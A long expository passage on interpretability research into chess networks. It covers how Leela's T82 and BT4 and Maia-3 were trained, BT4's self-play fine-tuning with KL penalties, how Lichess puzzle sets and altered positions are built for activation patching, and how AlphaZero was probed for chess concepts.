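| T82 | An earlier Leela network, with search | Visit counts |
| BT4 (Leela-CF) | A Leela transformer of about 100 million weights, with search | Visit counts |
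| Maia-3 | People on Lichess | The move played |
| BT4 as fine-tuned by Miłosz and colleagues | The network in training, without search | None; the expected result decides |

By late 2024, most of the networks in use with the engine had been trained on stored search games, so that is a reasonable default assumption for a recent Leela network whose history nobody has documented.

The two accounts of T82's training seem to conflict but can both be true. Jenner and colleagues write that the project trained T82 by supervised learning (training on fixed examples with known targets) on searches by an earlier model, rather than directly with tree search. Sandmann and colleagues write that Leela's training follows the AlphaZero paradigm, and they describe the games as self-play in which "a Leela network" guides the search. They don't claim that this network was T82, so it could be the earlier model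 that Jenner and colleagues mention. The losses they describe don't depend on which network produced the data.

Jenner and colleagues identify their network as T2 from lepned's puzzle comparison. Unlike T80, T2 had not gone through reinforcement learning. This fits their account of the training, although it means the same network has two labels.

The two kinds of training differ when the search is wrong. Suppose the sacrifice in the example has a refutation that 800 visits were too few to find. In AlphaZero's loop, the network learns to favour the sacrifice, so later searches of similar positions give it a higher prior and explore it more deeply. Eventually they find the refutation, and the target for the sacrifice drops. With stored games, the target stays at 0.80 however often the network trains on the position. T82 can correct such an error only if other stored games contain the refutation.

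Most look-ahead experiments on T82 use a version that was fine-tuned to remove its dependence on past positions. Jenner and colleagues first tried simpler fixes, such as feeding in zeros or repeating the current position. These usually made little difference, but in some positions the output changed a lot for no clear reason. The fine-tuned version matched the original's strength on their puzzles and in games against it. Some attention heads they had already interpreted still seemed to do the same job after fine-tuning, though Jenner and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

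### How BT4 learned from another network's searches

Monroe and colleagues say they distilled Leela into their networks, meaning that they trained them on stored search games. Playing the games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method, because each move requires hundreds of network evaluations. The team skipped this step by using games from an April 2024 Leela reinforcement learning run, in which a transformer of about 100 million weights searched 600 positions per move. They kept only games played after that network had stopped improving.

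BT4 was therefore not trained on the weak games from early in a self-play run, whereas AlphaZero's network learned from its own games at every level of play. It is an open question whether that early training leaves traces in a finished network.

The new network, with 191 million weights, became stronger than the one that had produced its training data, because it is almost twice as large and its targets came from the earlier network's searches, which are much stronger than a single pass through that network. The developers used the same method to train all the networks with which Leela beat Stockfish in the TCEC cup and Swiss tournaments.

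Monroe and colleagues identify the older network only by its size and design, which fit T82. BT4 may therefore have learned from games that T82 or a close relative played.

They also report that, in early experiments, networks reached virtually the same strength whether convolutional networks or transformers had guided the search in their training games. They give no figures, and equal strength doesn't mean that the networks work the same way inside. Still, the result suggests that the quality of the search matters far more than the type of network guiding it.

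### Networks that imitate people

Maia-3 has the same architecture as BT4 but was trained on blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most players there have middling ratings, so Monroe and colleagues resampled the games to give every skill level equal weight. The network also receives both players' ratings as input. The largest version predicts 57.1% of human moves.

How much a network gains from seeing past positions depends on what it is trained to predict. In a 5-million-weight version of Maia-3, adding the seven preceding positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gain for weak players. T82 lost no strength when Jenner and colleagues removed its history input. The best move depends almost entirely on the current position, but a person's next move also depends on the plan they were following. Evidence that Maia-3 stores information about earlier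 moves would therefore give little reason to expect the same in T82.

### Altered targets and public checkpoints

Some Leela training has used targets other than plain visit counts and game results. Miłosz and colleagues give the general form of the policy target as N(a)^(1/τ), scaled to add up to one. With τ = 1, this is each move's share of visits. With τ = 0.5, the sacrifice's target in the example would rise from 80% to 96%, so a network trained on it would assign higher probabilities to its top moves without being better at chess. They add that recent Leela training can also use a search method called Gumbel MuZero, which samples the candidate moves at the root without repetition and returns an improved policy in place of visit counts.

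The value target can change too. Leela's code includes a tool called the rescorer, which can correct the results of stored games using endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Suppose a game reaches a rook endgame that is a draw with correct play, and White then blunders and loses. The rescorer can change the label on the positions before the blunder from a loss for White to a draw. A network trained on corrected games has learned partly from exact calculation, so anyone claiming that a Leela network learned endgames from self-play alone should check whether its training run used the rescorer.

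To study how a network learns, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. Leela's self-play runs routinely produce many checkpoints, and older networks remain available for download. But the training data in these runs change along with the network. If a concept appears in the network halfway through a run, the network may have been unable to learn it earlier, or the earlier games may not have contained it.

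Stored games would avoid this problem because the data stay the same throughout. But the BT4 file that Miłosz and colleagues used comes from the end of training. The step count in its name is 6,147,500, and Monroe and colleagues last cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at 5.47 million. The file also averages weights from several steps, so it doesn't match the network at any single step.

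### Fine-tuning BT4 to play without search

Miłosz and colleagues argue that training on stored searches is poor preparation for playing without search, for two reasons. First, a search's visit counts only approximate the best move for a player who must also play the next turn without search. For example, a sacrifice that needs five precise follow-up moves may be right for the full engine but wrong for a policy that chooses each move in a single pass. Second, a network playing without search makes mistakes that lead to positions seldom seen in games played with search.

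Their remedy was to let BT4 play itself without search:

1. The network plays 1,024 games in parallel and chooses each move at random according to its policy. It plays more decisively when its value output is confident of the result.
2. After each move, the program compares the player's expected score before and after it. The expected score *v* is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The difference is the move's advantage: A = (1 − v(new position)) − v(old position). The new value is subtracted from 1 because it is the opponent's turn.
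3. Training raises the probability of moves with a positive advantage and lowers that of moves with a negative one.

If a player's expected score is 0.60 before a move and the opponent's is 0.25 after it, the advantage is (1 − 0.25) − 0.60 = +0.15, and the move becomes more likely. The team repeated this for 2,000 steps, or about 2 million moves.

The policy may settle on a few moves and stop trying others, so it can't discover whether any of them are better. This happened when the team used no safeguard. From the starting position, the policy gave one four-move line 99.9% of the probability, whereas covering 95% of the original BT4's play takes about 22,000 lines.

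As a safeguard, they added a penalty for moving away from the original network:

penalty = Σ p_BT4(a) · log(p_BT4(a) / p_new(a))

This is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. On its own, it would train the network to copy BT4's outputs, so the method combines self-play with distillation from another network. Swapping the two policies gives the reverse divergence, which is more common in training language models. Suppose BT4 gives three moves 60%, 30% and 10%, and the new policy gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. The forward penalty is 0.96 and the reverse penalty is 0.42. If the new policy gives the two minor moves 0%, the forward penalty becomes infinite, but the reverse penalty rises only to 0.51. The forward version therefore more reliably stops the new policy from dropping alternative moves.

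The team compared these penalties with a standard entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over all legal moves. As a control, they trained BT4 for 2,000 steps directly on solutions to puzzles that were not in the tests.

| Version | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Elo change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BT4 | 93.85% | 60.01% | – |
| Self-play, no safeguard | 94.06% | 60.50% | +9.8 |
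| Self-play, entropy bonus | 94.90% | 62.30% | −5.8 |
| Self-play, reverse KL | 94.83% | 62.67% | +16.2 |
| Self-play, forward KL | 94.87% | 62.67% | +11.7 |
| Trained on puzzle solutions | 96.80% | 67.95% | −258.0 |

The first column covers 100,000 Lichess puzzles, and the second covers 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher. The Elo changes are for play without search and have a margin of error of 8 to 9 points.

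Self-play clearly improved puzzle solving when the team used one of the safeguards, but the gains in playing strength are small. Each row is a single training run with the best of several settings, which tends to exaggerate gains. Without the adjustment for confidence, forward KL reached +16.6 Elo, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for reverse KL. Miłosz and colleagues don't claim that either is better for playing strength.

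The control gained by far the most on puzzles but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Its policy got better at positions where one move wins and much worse at playing whole games. This matters for interpretability because most experiments on Leela networks use puzzles, and a puzzle score is weak evidence of how a network handles ordinary positions.

Self-play mostly promoted moves to which BT4's policy already gave substantial probability. In 71% of the positions where BT4 chose wrongly, its policy had ranked the solution second. The forward KL version corrected about 41% of the errors where BT4 had given the solution more than 30% probability, and none of the 390 where it had given less than 5%. In one puzzle, BT4's value output rated the position after a queen sacrifice as a certain win, while its policy ranked the sacrifice third. That value estimate could correct the policy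 once the move came up in self-play.

The team expected gains of this kind because Sandmann and colleagues had found that T82 often drops solutions that appear in its earlier layers. But the team measured only the fine-tuned networks' outputs, so it's unknown whether fine-tuning changed what happens in those layers.

### Which claims depend on the kind of training

Some claims about a network depend only on what it was trained to predict, not on who played the games. If looking ahead helps a network predict visit counts, then training favoured it in AlphaZero, T82 and BT4 alike. Jenner and colleagues rely on this when they call T82's training objective similar to the usual one. Training on visit counts is also enough to justify reading a policy probability as a predicted share of visits. That reading doesn't apply to Maia-3, where 30% means that about three in ten players of that rating would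 choose the move, or to the fine-tuned BT4, whose policy is no longer trained to predict visit counts.

Other claims apply only to a network that played its own training games. If T82 avoids sharp positions, the reason can't be that it lost training games in them, because it played none. It may have picked up the habit from the searches of the earlier network, whose games do reflect that network's weaknesses. Similarly, AlphaZero's network had to help find good endgame play before it could learn it, while T82 had examples from stored games. The order in which T82 learned chess ideas would therefore show which ones are easy to learn, not which ones self-play finds first.

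Even AlphaZero's training did not literally reward the network for winning. Both of its losses reward correct prediction, and the search turns those predictions into better play. Its policy never played a training game without search. The fine-tuned BT4 is the only network in the table that chose moves without search and had its policy adjusted according to their expected results. This makes it a better subject than T82 for studying a network that training has pushed directly towards winning.

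Monroe and colleagues' finding that smolgen mostly supplies geometry comes from Maia-3, a network that learned human moves. The finding probably carries over to BT4, because the rules of chess are the same for people and engines. A researcher could test the effect of self-play itself by comparing T2 and T80, which share an architecture. If Jenner and colleagues are right that their network is T2, their work already provides the T2 half of that comparison.

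## Chess puzzles and altered positions as test data

Researchers mostly study Leela networks on Lichess puzzles rather than positions from ordinary play. They usually keep only a small part of the puzzle database, and activation patching also requires an altered version of each position. Which puzzles they keep and how they alter the positions both affect what an experiment can find.

### What a Lichess puzzle is

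A Lichess puzzle is a position from a real game in which one side has just made a mistake and the other side has exactly one good answer. Lichess also lists the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides, which ends with a move by the solver.

For example, one record in *lichess puzzles*, a copy of the database on Hugging Face, starts with White mistakenly moving the queen to d6. Black answers with rook to d8, attacking the queen. If the white queen takes the black queen on b6, Black's rook takes the rook on d1 and soon gives checkmate. White's best move is to take the rook on d8, losing the queen to a bishop. The puzzle has a rating of 1,429, and people have played it more than 26,000 times.

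Lichess built the database by going through 300 million games that already had computer analysis and re-examining interesting positions with Stockfish, at 40 million positions per search. Software then added tags such as "endgame", and users refine the tags by voting. Lichess rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the user and the puzzle, so its rating rises when people fail to solve it. The database held 5.4 million puzzles in October 2025 and grows every month.

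According to the counts on Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*, 15% of puzzles require one move by the solver, 51% require two, 26% require three and 8% require four or more. If each side's turn counts as a move, these solutions are one, three, five and at least seven moves long. About 31% of all puzzles end in checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues point out that in the others, the alternatives to the solution are clearly worse but don't always lose.

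Chess has no standard definition of a puzzle, according to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), so results about puzzles in this research concern the positions that Lichess's procedure accepts. Lichess releases these positions into the public domain under the Creative Commons CC0 dedication, so researchers can republish any selection of them.

In many puzzles, the first move is good only because of what follows, which makes puzzles useful for studying look-ahead. The annotated line also shows which later moves to look for inside the network, and on which squares. The answers come from Stockfish, so they don't depend on any Leela network's evaluation. T82 was trained on engine games, so its training data probably included few of these positions, which come from human games. Jenner and colleagues use puzzles because they want positions that are hard to judge by simple rules of thumb,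 and they don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Many Lichess puzzles are easy. If the solution is to take an undefended queen, a network can find it without considering any later move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles whose lines had at least three moves, then removed the easy ones with the help of a much weaker network, Little Demon 2. It is a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 weights; T82 has about 280 times as many.

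They kept a puzzle only if it met all of these conditions:

1. Little Demon 2 gives none of the solver's moves more than 10%.
2. T82 gives every one of the solver's moves at least 50%.
3. Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

In one puzzle from the resulting set, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn must take it. The capture opens the h-file, and White moves a rook from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Each network receives the position before each move as a separate input. The probabilities here are invented:

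| Move | Little Demon 2 | T82 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 | 3% | 74% | At most 10%; at least 50% |
| Pawn takes knight | 100% | – | At least 50% |
| Rook to h4, checkmate | 6% | 98% | At most 10%; at least 50% |

The puzzle would be excluded if Little Demon 2 gave the rook move 30%, even though that network had missed the knight move. It would also be excluded if T82 gave the knight move 45% and every other move less, even though T82 would play the right move.

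The condition on the opponent's reply makes it possible to test whether T82 represents the third move. If Black had two equally good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and no probe could reliably predict it from the first position. But the condition excludes positions where the opponent has more than one good reply. In the patching experiments, the squares of the opponent's reply mattered little, and Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is so obvious in their puzzles.

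Jenner and colleagues used a small network rather than Lichess's ratings to pick hard puzzles, because the ratings measure what people find hard and because using a network also works in domains without human ratings. They chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and judging whether they seemed interesting, and did not adjust the thresholds after seeing interpretability results. This rules out one kind of circularity, in which researchers change the test set until the effect they are looking for appears.

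Other accounts of the filter differ. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reuses the set but gives the limits for Little Demon 2 as 5% on the first move and 70% on the reply. Sandmann and colleagues applied the criteria again and got 23,601 puzzles, about 1,100 more than the original. A newer copy of the database or slightly different thresholds could explain the larger count. Follow-up studies can avoid the problem by downloading the finished set from HumanCompatibleAI's *leela-interp*, the code page for the original study, which also has the unfiltered puzzles, Little Demon 2 and the scripts that rebuild everything.

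### How the altered positions are made

Jenner and colleagues automated the search for altered positions to use in activation patching. They wanted a change that spoils the puzzle's solution for a reason a shallow rule of thumb would miss. Random changes would be of little use, because most small ones don't affect the best move and large ones change activations all over the board.

For each puzzle, a program tries every way of adding a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removing a pawn, or moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. It makes only one of these changes at a time and discards illegal positions, such as those where the player who has just moved is in check. This typically leaves a few hundred candidates.

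The program then applies three tests. T82's probability for the original solution must fall below 10%. Little Demon 2's log odds for that move must not fall by more than 0.2 (equivalent to a drop in probability from 5% to 4.1%, for example). T82's value output for the solver (the probability of a win minus that of a loss) must not rise by more than 0.1.

Here is how this might work for the knight sacrifice. Jenner and colleagues show an altered position in which h6 is the changed square. A pawn there would stand between the rook on h4 and the black king, so the sacrifice would only lose a knight. The other changes and all the numbers are invented:

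| Change | T82's probability for the sacrifice | Little Demon 2's log odds | T82's value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pawn added far from the action | 73% | −0.02 | 0.00 | Rejected: the sacrifice still works |
| A second black pawn guarding g6 | 4% | −0.90 | −0.50 | Rejected: the weak network notices |
| Black's queen moved to where White can take it | 3% | −0.10 | +0.40 | Rejected: White has something better |
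| A pawn added on h6 | 2% | −0.05 | −0.60 | Passes |

Usually several candidates pass, and the program picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's whole policy least. It measures the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two policies P and Q with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a) · log(Q(a) / M(a))

Suppose Little Demon 2 gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the original position. If one alteration changes these to 48%, 31% and 21%, the divergence is 0.0002. If another changes them to 20%, 50% and 30%, the divergence is 0.05. The program ranks the first alteration higher because its divergence is lower.

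T82 gives the solution a probability of at least 50% in the original position and less than 10% in the altered one. These thresholds guarantee that the solution's log odds differ greatly between the two runs, by more than 2.2. Patching then shows which squares and layers carry the information behind this difference.

The tests also influence where that information is likely to be. Little Demon 2 tends to respond to changes that affect the first move directly, such as a new pawn attacking its target square, so the tests exclude these changes. The remaining alterations often spoil a later move in the line, as the pawn on h6 does. They are well suited to testing for look-ahead, but the h6 pawn could also affect a network that had only learned that knight sacrifices on g6 need an open h-file.

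### T82 without past positions

The official T82 file, T82-768x15x24h-swa-5230000, also takes past positions as input, and these would contradict an altered board. If the program removes a pawn that has stood on b2 all game, the input shows the pawn vanishing without a capture. If the program moves a rook to a random square, the input could show a move that no rook can make.

Creating a believable history for every altered position would be much harder than altering one board. Jenner and colleagues tried simpler substitutes, as well as inventing a legal but meaningless sequence of earlier positions. But T82's output sometimes depended on which substitute they used, and in a patching experiment a researcher could easily mistake a change caused by the substitute history for an effect of the patch.

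This is why they ran all their experiments on the version of T82 that they had fine-tuned to work without a history. Cruz used the same version. They give the aim of the fine-tuning but not its loss, data or length.

Removing the history makes puzzles a cleaner test. A Lichess puzzle begins right after the opponent's mistake, and the original T82 could identify that move by comparing the current position with the previous one. It could then have learned to look for the solution near the piece that had just moved. The fine-tuned version has to find the solution from the board alone. It also can't detect repeated positions, so it can't predict a draw by repetition, but this rarely matters in a puzzle with a forced win.

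These results apply to the fine-tuned network, and there is only anecdotal evidence that it works like the original. Someone with both networks could settle this by repeating the main experiments on the original T82, using only alterations that don't conflict with the earlier board positions it takes as input.

### What the filter selects

The filter strongly favours sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues report that the first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the kept puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. This usually means the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. If the 47% applies to all 900,000 starting puzzles, the filter kept about 4.4% of the puzzles where the two moves land on the same square and only 0.8% of the others.

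Jenner and colleagues suspect that sacrifices are especially hard for the weak network. The condition on the opponent's reply probably also contributes, because taking a piece is often the obvious response. The imbalance affects the findings because most of the look-ahead effects are stronger in puzzles where the two squares are the same. An average over the whole set therefore mainly reflects how T82 handles sacrifices and exchanges.

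The filter also removes every puzzle that T82 fails. In the first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues argued that there is no reason to expect a network to represent the correct line when it plays the wrong move. The published version makes the weaker argument that T82 may be representing some incorrect line, and researchers wouldn't know which one to look for. This is a fair reason to start with solved puzzles, but a set without failures can't show whether look-ahead separates T82's successes from its mistakes. The failures also contain more than the original argument assumed. Using similar criteria, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles that T82 solves in an intermediate layer but not in its final output.

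Even for solved puzzles, the filter does not show that T82 calculated the whole line before its first move. It tests the rook move after the knight is gone, when checkmate is one move away. T82 could have chosen the knight move for another reason and found the checkmate only at that point. The condition on the weak network makes this less likely, because it removes puzzles whose first move is natural enough for a small network to pick.

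A puzzle can be hard for Little Demon 2 without requiring calculation. The last move of the knight sacrifice puzzle is an immediate checkmate, which a player can verify without looking further ahead, yet Little Demon 2 gives it a probability of at most 10%. Part of the reason may be that the rook crosses four files to reach h4, and long-range moves are harder for a small convolutional network than for a transformer like T82.

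T82 can also store far more patterns than Little Demon 2. Sacrificing a piece to open a file against the enemy king, for example, is a standard idea that T82 may have learned from thousands of games. A puzzle based on this idea would then pass the filter because T82 recognised a pattern that Little Demon 2 never learned. The filter makes look-ahead more likely to be useful, but only experiments on T82's internals can show whether the network uses it. Replacing Little Demon 2 with an equally small transformer would at least remove the difference in design.

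### The unfiltered set of Ruoss and colleagues

To measure strength, researchers mostly use a different set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, from the DeepMind team that trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports puzzle ratings from 399 to 2867. The puzzles were chosen without using a network, so they range from easy to hard and include some that networks solve and some that they fail to solve.

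A network solves a puzzle only if it plays all the solver's moves correctly, which makes long puzzles harder. A network that found each move with 95% probability, independently of the others, would solve 90% of puzzles with two solving moves and 81% of those with four. Sandmann and colleagues also accept a different line if it ends in checkmate.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on Lichess games, so they checked whether their test positions also appeared in the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions did, compared with 14.7% of positions in a test set drawn from ordinary games. Many games share the same opening moves, while puzzles mostly come from later in the game.

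The score also depends on how a network chooses its moves. Ruoss and colleagues report that Leela's policy solves 88.6% of the puzzles. The same network solved 95.9% when they used its value output to evaluate the position after every legal move. The value output may therefore already identify the right move in a puzzle that the policy fails. Ruoss and colleagues describe this network, T82, as convolutional, which conflicts with every other account of it. Sandmann and colleagues measured the same 88.6% for the T82 transformer, so the description is probably a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues also give AlphaZero's policy 56.1%, less than the 61.0% that Monroe and Chalmers report.

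### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz reused Jenner and colleagues' puzzle set for lines of three and five moves and built two more sets from the full Lichess database, which then had 4,062,423 puzzles. The table compares the conditions stated in each study. Cruz's conditions for T82 cover both the solver's moves and the opponent's reply.

| Set | Puzzles | Little Demon 2 | T82 |
|---|---|---|---|
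| Ruoss and colleagues | 10,000 | – | – |
| Jenner and colleagues | 22,500 | At most 10% for each solving move, at least 50% for the reply | At least 50% for each solving move |
| Cruz, seven moves | 2,200 | At most 20% for the first move | At least 50% for each of the first three moves |
| Cruz, two lines | 609 | At most 5% for the first move, at least 70% for the reply | At least 30% for each of two first moves, at least 70% for the moves that follow |

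The seven-move set has looser conditions because long puzzles are scarce. A puzzle can be included even if T82 fails to find the fifth or seventh move when given the position just before it. If a probe can't decode the seventh move from T82's activations, that may be because T82 would not have played it.

Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares where the moves land. The label 112 means that the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. The label 123 means that all three land on different squares. The rook puzzle with three moves to d8 would be 111. Longer lines get longer labels, and an M in front marks a line that ends in checkmate. This sorting separates sacrifices from other puzzles, whereas an average over the whole set combines them. In most of the study, Cruz analyses only groups of at least 50 puzzles.

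The two-line set tests whether T82 considers more than one continuation. In each puzzle, T82 must be split between two first moves, one of them correct, and strongly favor one continuation after each. The first and third moves of the two lines must land on four different squares, so that a patch on one square affects only one of these moves. Cruz also excluded checkmates, because T82 seems to process them differently. An altered position must keep both first moves legal but make them much less attractive.

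Only about one puzzle in 6,700 met all these conditions. In half to two thirds of those that did, T82 still rates one of the two first moves noticeably higher than the other. Cruz shows patching results for groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, so a few unusual positions could shift a group's average.

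## Chess concepts inside the networks: probes and learned features

Researchers also look inside chess networks for the ideas that players use to judge a position, such as material, king safety and pins. They mostly use ordinary positions instead of puzzles. The most thorough studies examine AlphaZero, so they set the standard for work on Leela.

### Three claims about a concept

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that gives each position a number. For example:

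- Material balance is the total value of a player's pieces minus the opponent's. With the usual values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), a player with a rook against a knight is 2 ahead.
- King safety is a graded score. A programmer has to decide how much each missing pawn or nearby attacker counts, so two engines can disagree about it.
- A pin can be a yes-or-no function, such as 1 if the player to move has a pawn pinned to the king and 0 otherwise. (A pinned piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.)

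If a probe on layer 8 of a network correctly identifies whether a pawn is pinned in 95% of new positions, the pin is *decodable* from that layer. But the network may not represent pins directly. It might only record which squares lie between the king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen, and the probe could combine this with the positions of the pawns.

To *represent* the pin itself, the network must contain some quantity that tracks it even in unusual positions where the pin occurs without the features that normally accompany it, or those features occur without the pin. That quantity may still have no effect on later layers. The network *uses* the concept only if changing the quantity changes the policy or value as a real change in the pin would.

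### Probing AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network for a million steps and saved copies along the way. The network has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations (256 per square). As concepts, they used parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, such as material, mobility, threats and king safety. They added 116 functions of their own, many for specific patterns like forks and pins. They drew positions from 100,000 human games, usually training each probe on 100,000 positions and testing it on 30,000 others.

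For a concept with graded values, training the probe means choosing weights *w* and a constant *b* that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ ‖w‖₁

Here *z* is the list of activations at one layer, *c* is the concept's value, and the sum runs over the N training positions. The first term keeps the probe's output w · z + b close to *c*. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, another function converts the output into a probability. The team trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and saved copy.

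They score a graded concept by r², the share of its variation that the probe predicts:

r² = 1 − Σ (c − prediction)² / Σ (c − average)²

Suppose the material balance in four test positions is −3, 0, 0 and +3, and the probe predicts −2, 0, 1 and 2. The squared errors add up to 3, and the true balances' squared differences from their average add up to 18, so r² is 1 − 3/18, or 0.83. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing gives 0 and 90% accuracy gives 0.80.

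McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report more results in a longer preprint with the same title. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes predicted Stockfish's total score for a position with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Many concepts were hard to decode until about 32,000 steps. After that, their probe scores rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off around layer 10. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, never became usefully decodable.

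Other concepts, including threats and Stockfish's material score, were easiest to decode in an early layer and much harder in later ones, so probing only the last layer would have missed them. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The results for concepts were much the same in a second training run from different random weights. Opening preferences were far less stable. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's two main replies are knight to f6 and pawn to a6. Four runs gave the knight move 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. So even between AlphaZero networks, findings about concepts carry over better than findings about preferred moves.

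### Concepts that go together with material

Stockfish's total score includes material, which makes the results of probing for it hard to interpret. Suppose material accounts for 70% of the variance in the score, and the other terms, such as king safety and mobility, vary independently of material. A probe that captures only material would then get an r² of 0.70. An r² of 0.75 would be only slightly higher, so it would be weak evidence that the network evaluates positions as Stockfish does.

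McGrath and colleagues compare their probes with three baselines. The first is a probe of the network's input. The second is a probe of the network before training, when its weights are random. An untrained network already mixes the input into thousands of new numbers, and a probe may find useful combinations among them by chance. The third is a probe trained to predict random labels.

None of the three baselines separates a concept from material. A researcher could do that by testing the probe only on positions with equal material. The r² values here are invented:

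| What the probe has to predict | Input | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number for each position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The player's own piece count | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| King safety, all positions | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| King safety, equal material only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A probe can decode the piece count everywhere, so a high score for it doesn't show that the network learned anything. Training seems to raise the probe's score for king safety by 0.35 over random weights, but by only 0.05 when material is equal. Most of what the probe found was therefore material. A side with more pieces tends to have a safer king because its opponent has fewer attackers.

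The random labels are a weak control, because no probe can predict numbers drawn independently for each test position. A stricter control would assign a random number to each combination of piece and square (say, 0.7 for a white knight on f3) and train the probe to predict the total over the board. This total has no meaning in chess, but like material, it is a sum over the pieces on the board. If the probe predicts it as well as it predicts material, its success with material shows only that the locations of the pieces can still be read from the activations.

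Probes can also miss information that is certainly there. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that a count of either player's pieces was decodable from the input and at every layer. The difference between the two counts became decodable only after training, and more so in deeper layers. Yet a linear probe on the input could compute the difference exactly, by subtracting one count from the other, if it were allowed enough weights.

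The penalty on weights is the likely cause. Each side's count falls as the game goes on, so a probe can estimate it from a few squares. But the difference between the two counts is usually small and depends on every piece. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers hold this difference in a compact form. For this concept, a rising score means the network has gathered scattered information into fewer activations.

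The probe's largest errors also help distinguish between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network represents as such. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was least accurate. Among these, the probe's score was higher for White than Stockfish's in 12 positions, and in all of them White could take Black's queen.

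Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to allow for such captures, because Stockfish keeps searching until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network benefits from anticipating the capture. The activations therefore probably hold AlphaZero's own evaluation, which usually agrees with Stockfish's. Another concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, became steadily easier to decode deeper in the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as further evidence of a minimal form of look-ahead.

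### Does AlphaZero use these concepts?

To relate the concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value output from the concept values:

predicted value = tanh(w · c + b)

Here *c* is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. When the list contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights came close to the usual piece values after 128,000 training steps. With six broader Stockfish concepts, material mattered early in training, while the weights of king safety, mobility and threats didn't grow substantially until about 32,000 steps.

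Vladimir Kramnik described a similar order from games between the saved copies, before seeing the other results. He thought the 32,000-step network beat the 16,000-step one because it evaluated material better, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

This is still weak evidence that the network uses the concepts, because the concept values come from the board, not from the network's activations. A network that evaluated positions in some other way but usually reached the same evaluations would produce similar weights. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

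They also explain that a causal test is difficult because many concepts can't change one at a time on the board. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving it out of danger puts the king in check. A researcher could instead change the activations directly, but that, like ablation, may put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

### Concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people may lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector *v*, a list with one number for each activation in a layer.

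They got these vectors from AlphaZero's tree search. In a given position, the search finds a best line and several worse ones. The team ran the network on each position in these lines and looked for the vector that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) are the activations after *t* moves of the best line, and z⁻(t) are those after *t* moves of a worse one. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 5) and then (3, 6) along the best line, and (4, 1) and then (5, 2) along the worse one. The vector (0, 1) meets both conditions, since 5 ≥ 1 and 6 ≥ 2, so the second activation is a candidate for what makes the best line better. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. As printed, the formula allows a vector of zeros, so the computation must include some further condition, such as a minimum gap.

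With 16,384 activations in a layer, many vectors will satisfy the conditions for one position and mean nothing elsewhere. The team therefore filtered them:

1. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that the network learned late in training.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
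3. They tested novelty by checking whether they could rebuild the vector more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass the last two steps. Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the vectors pick out positions with something in common.

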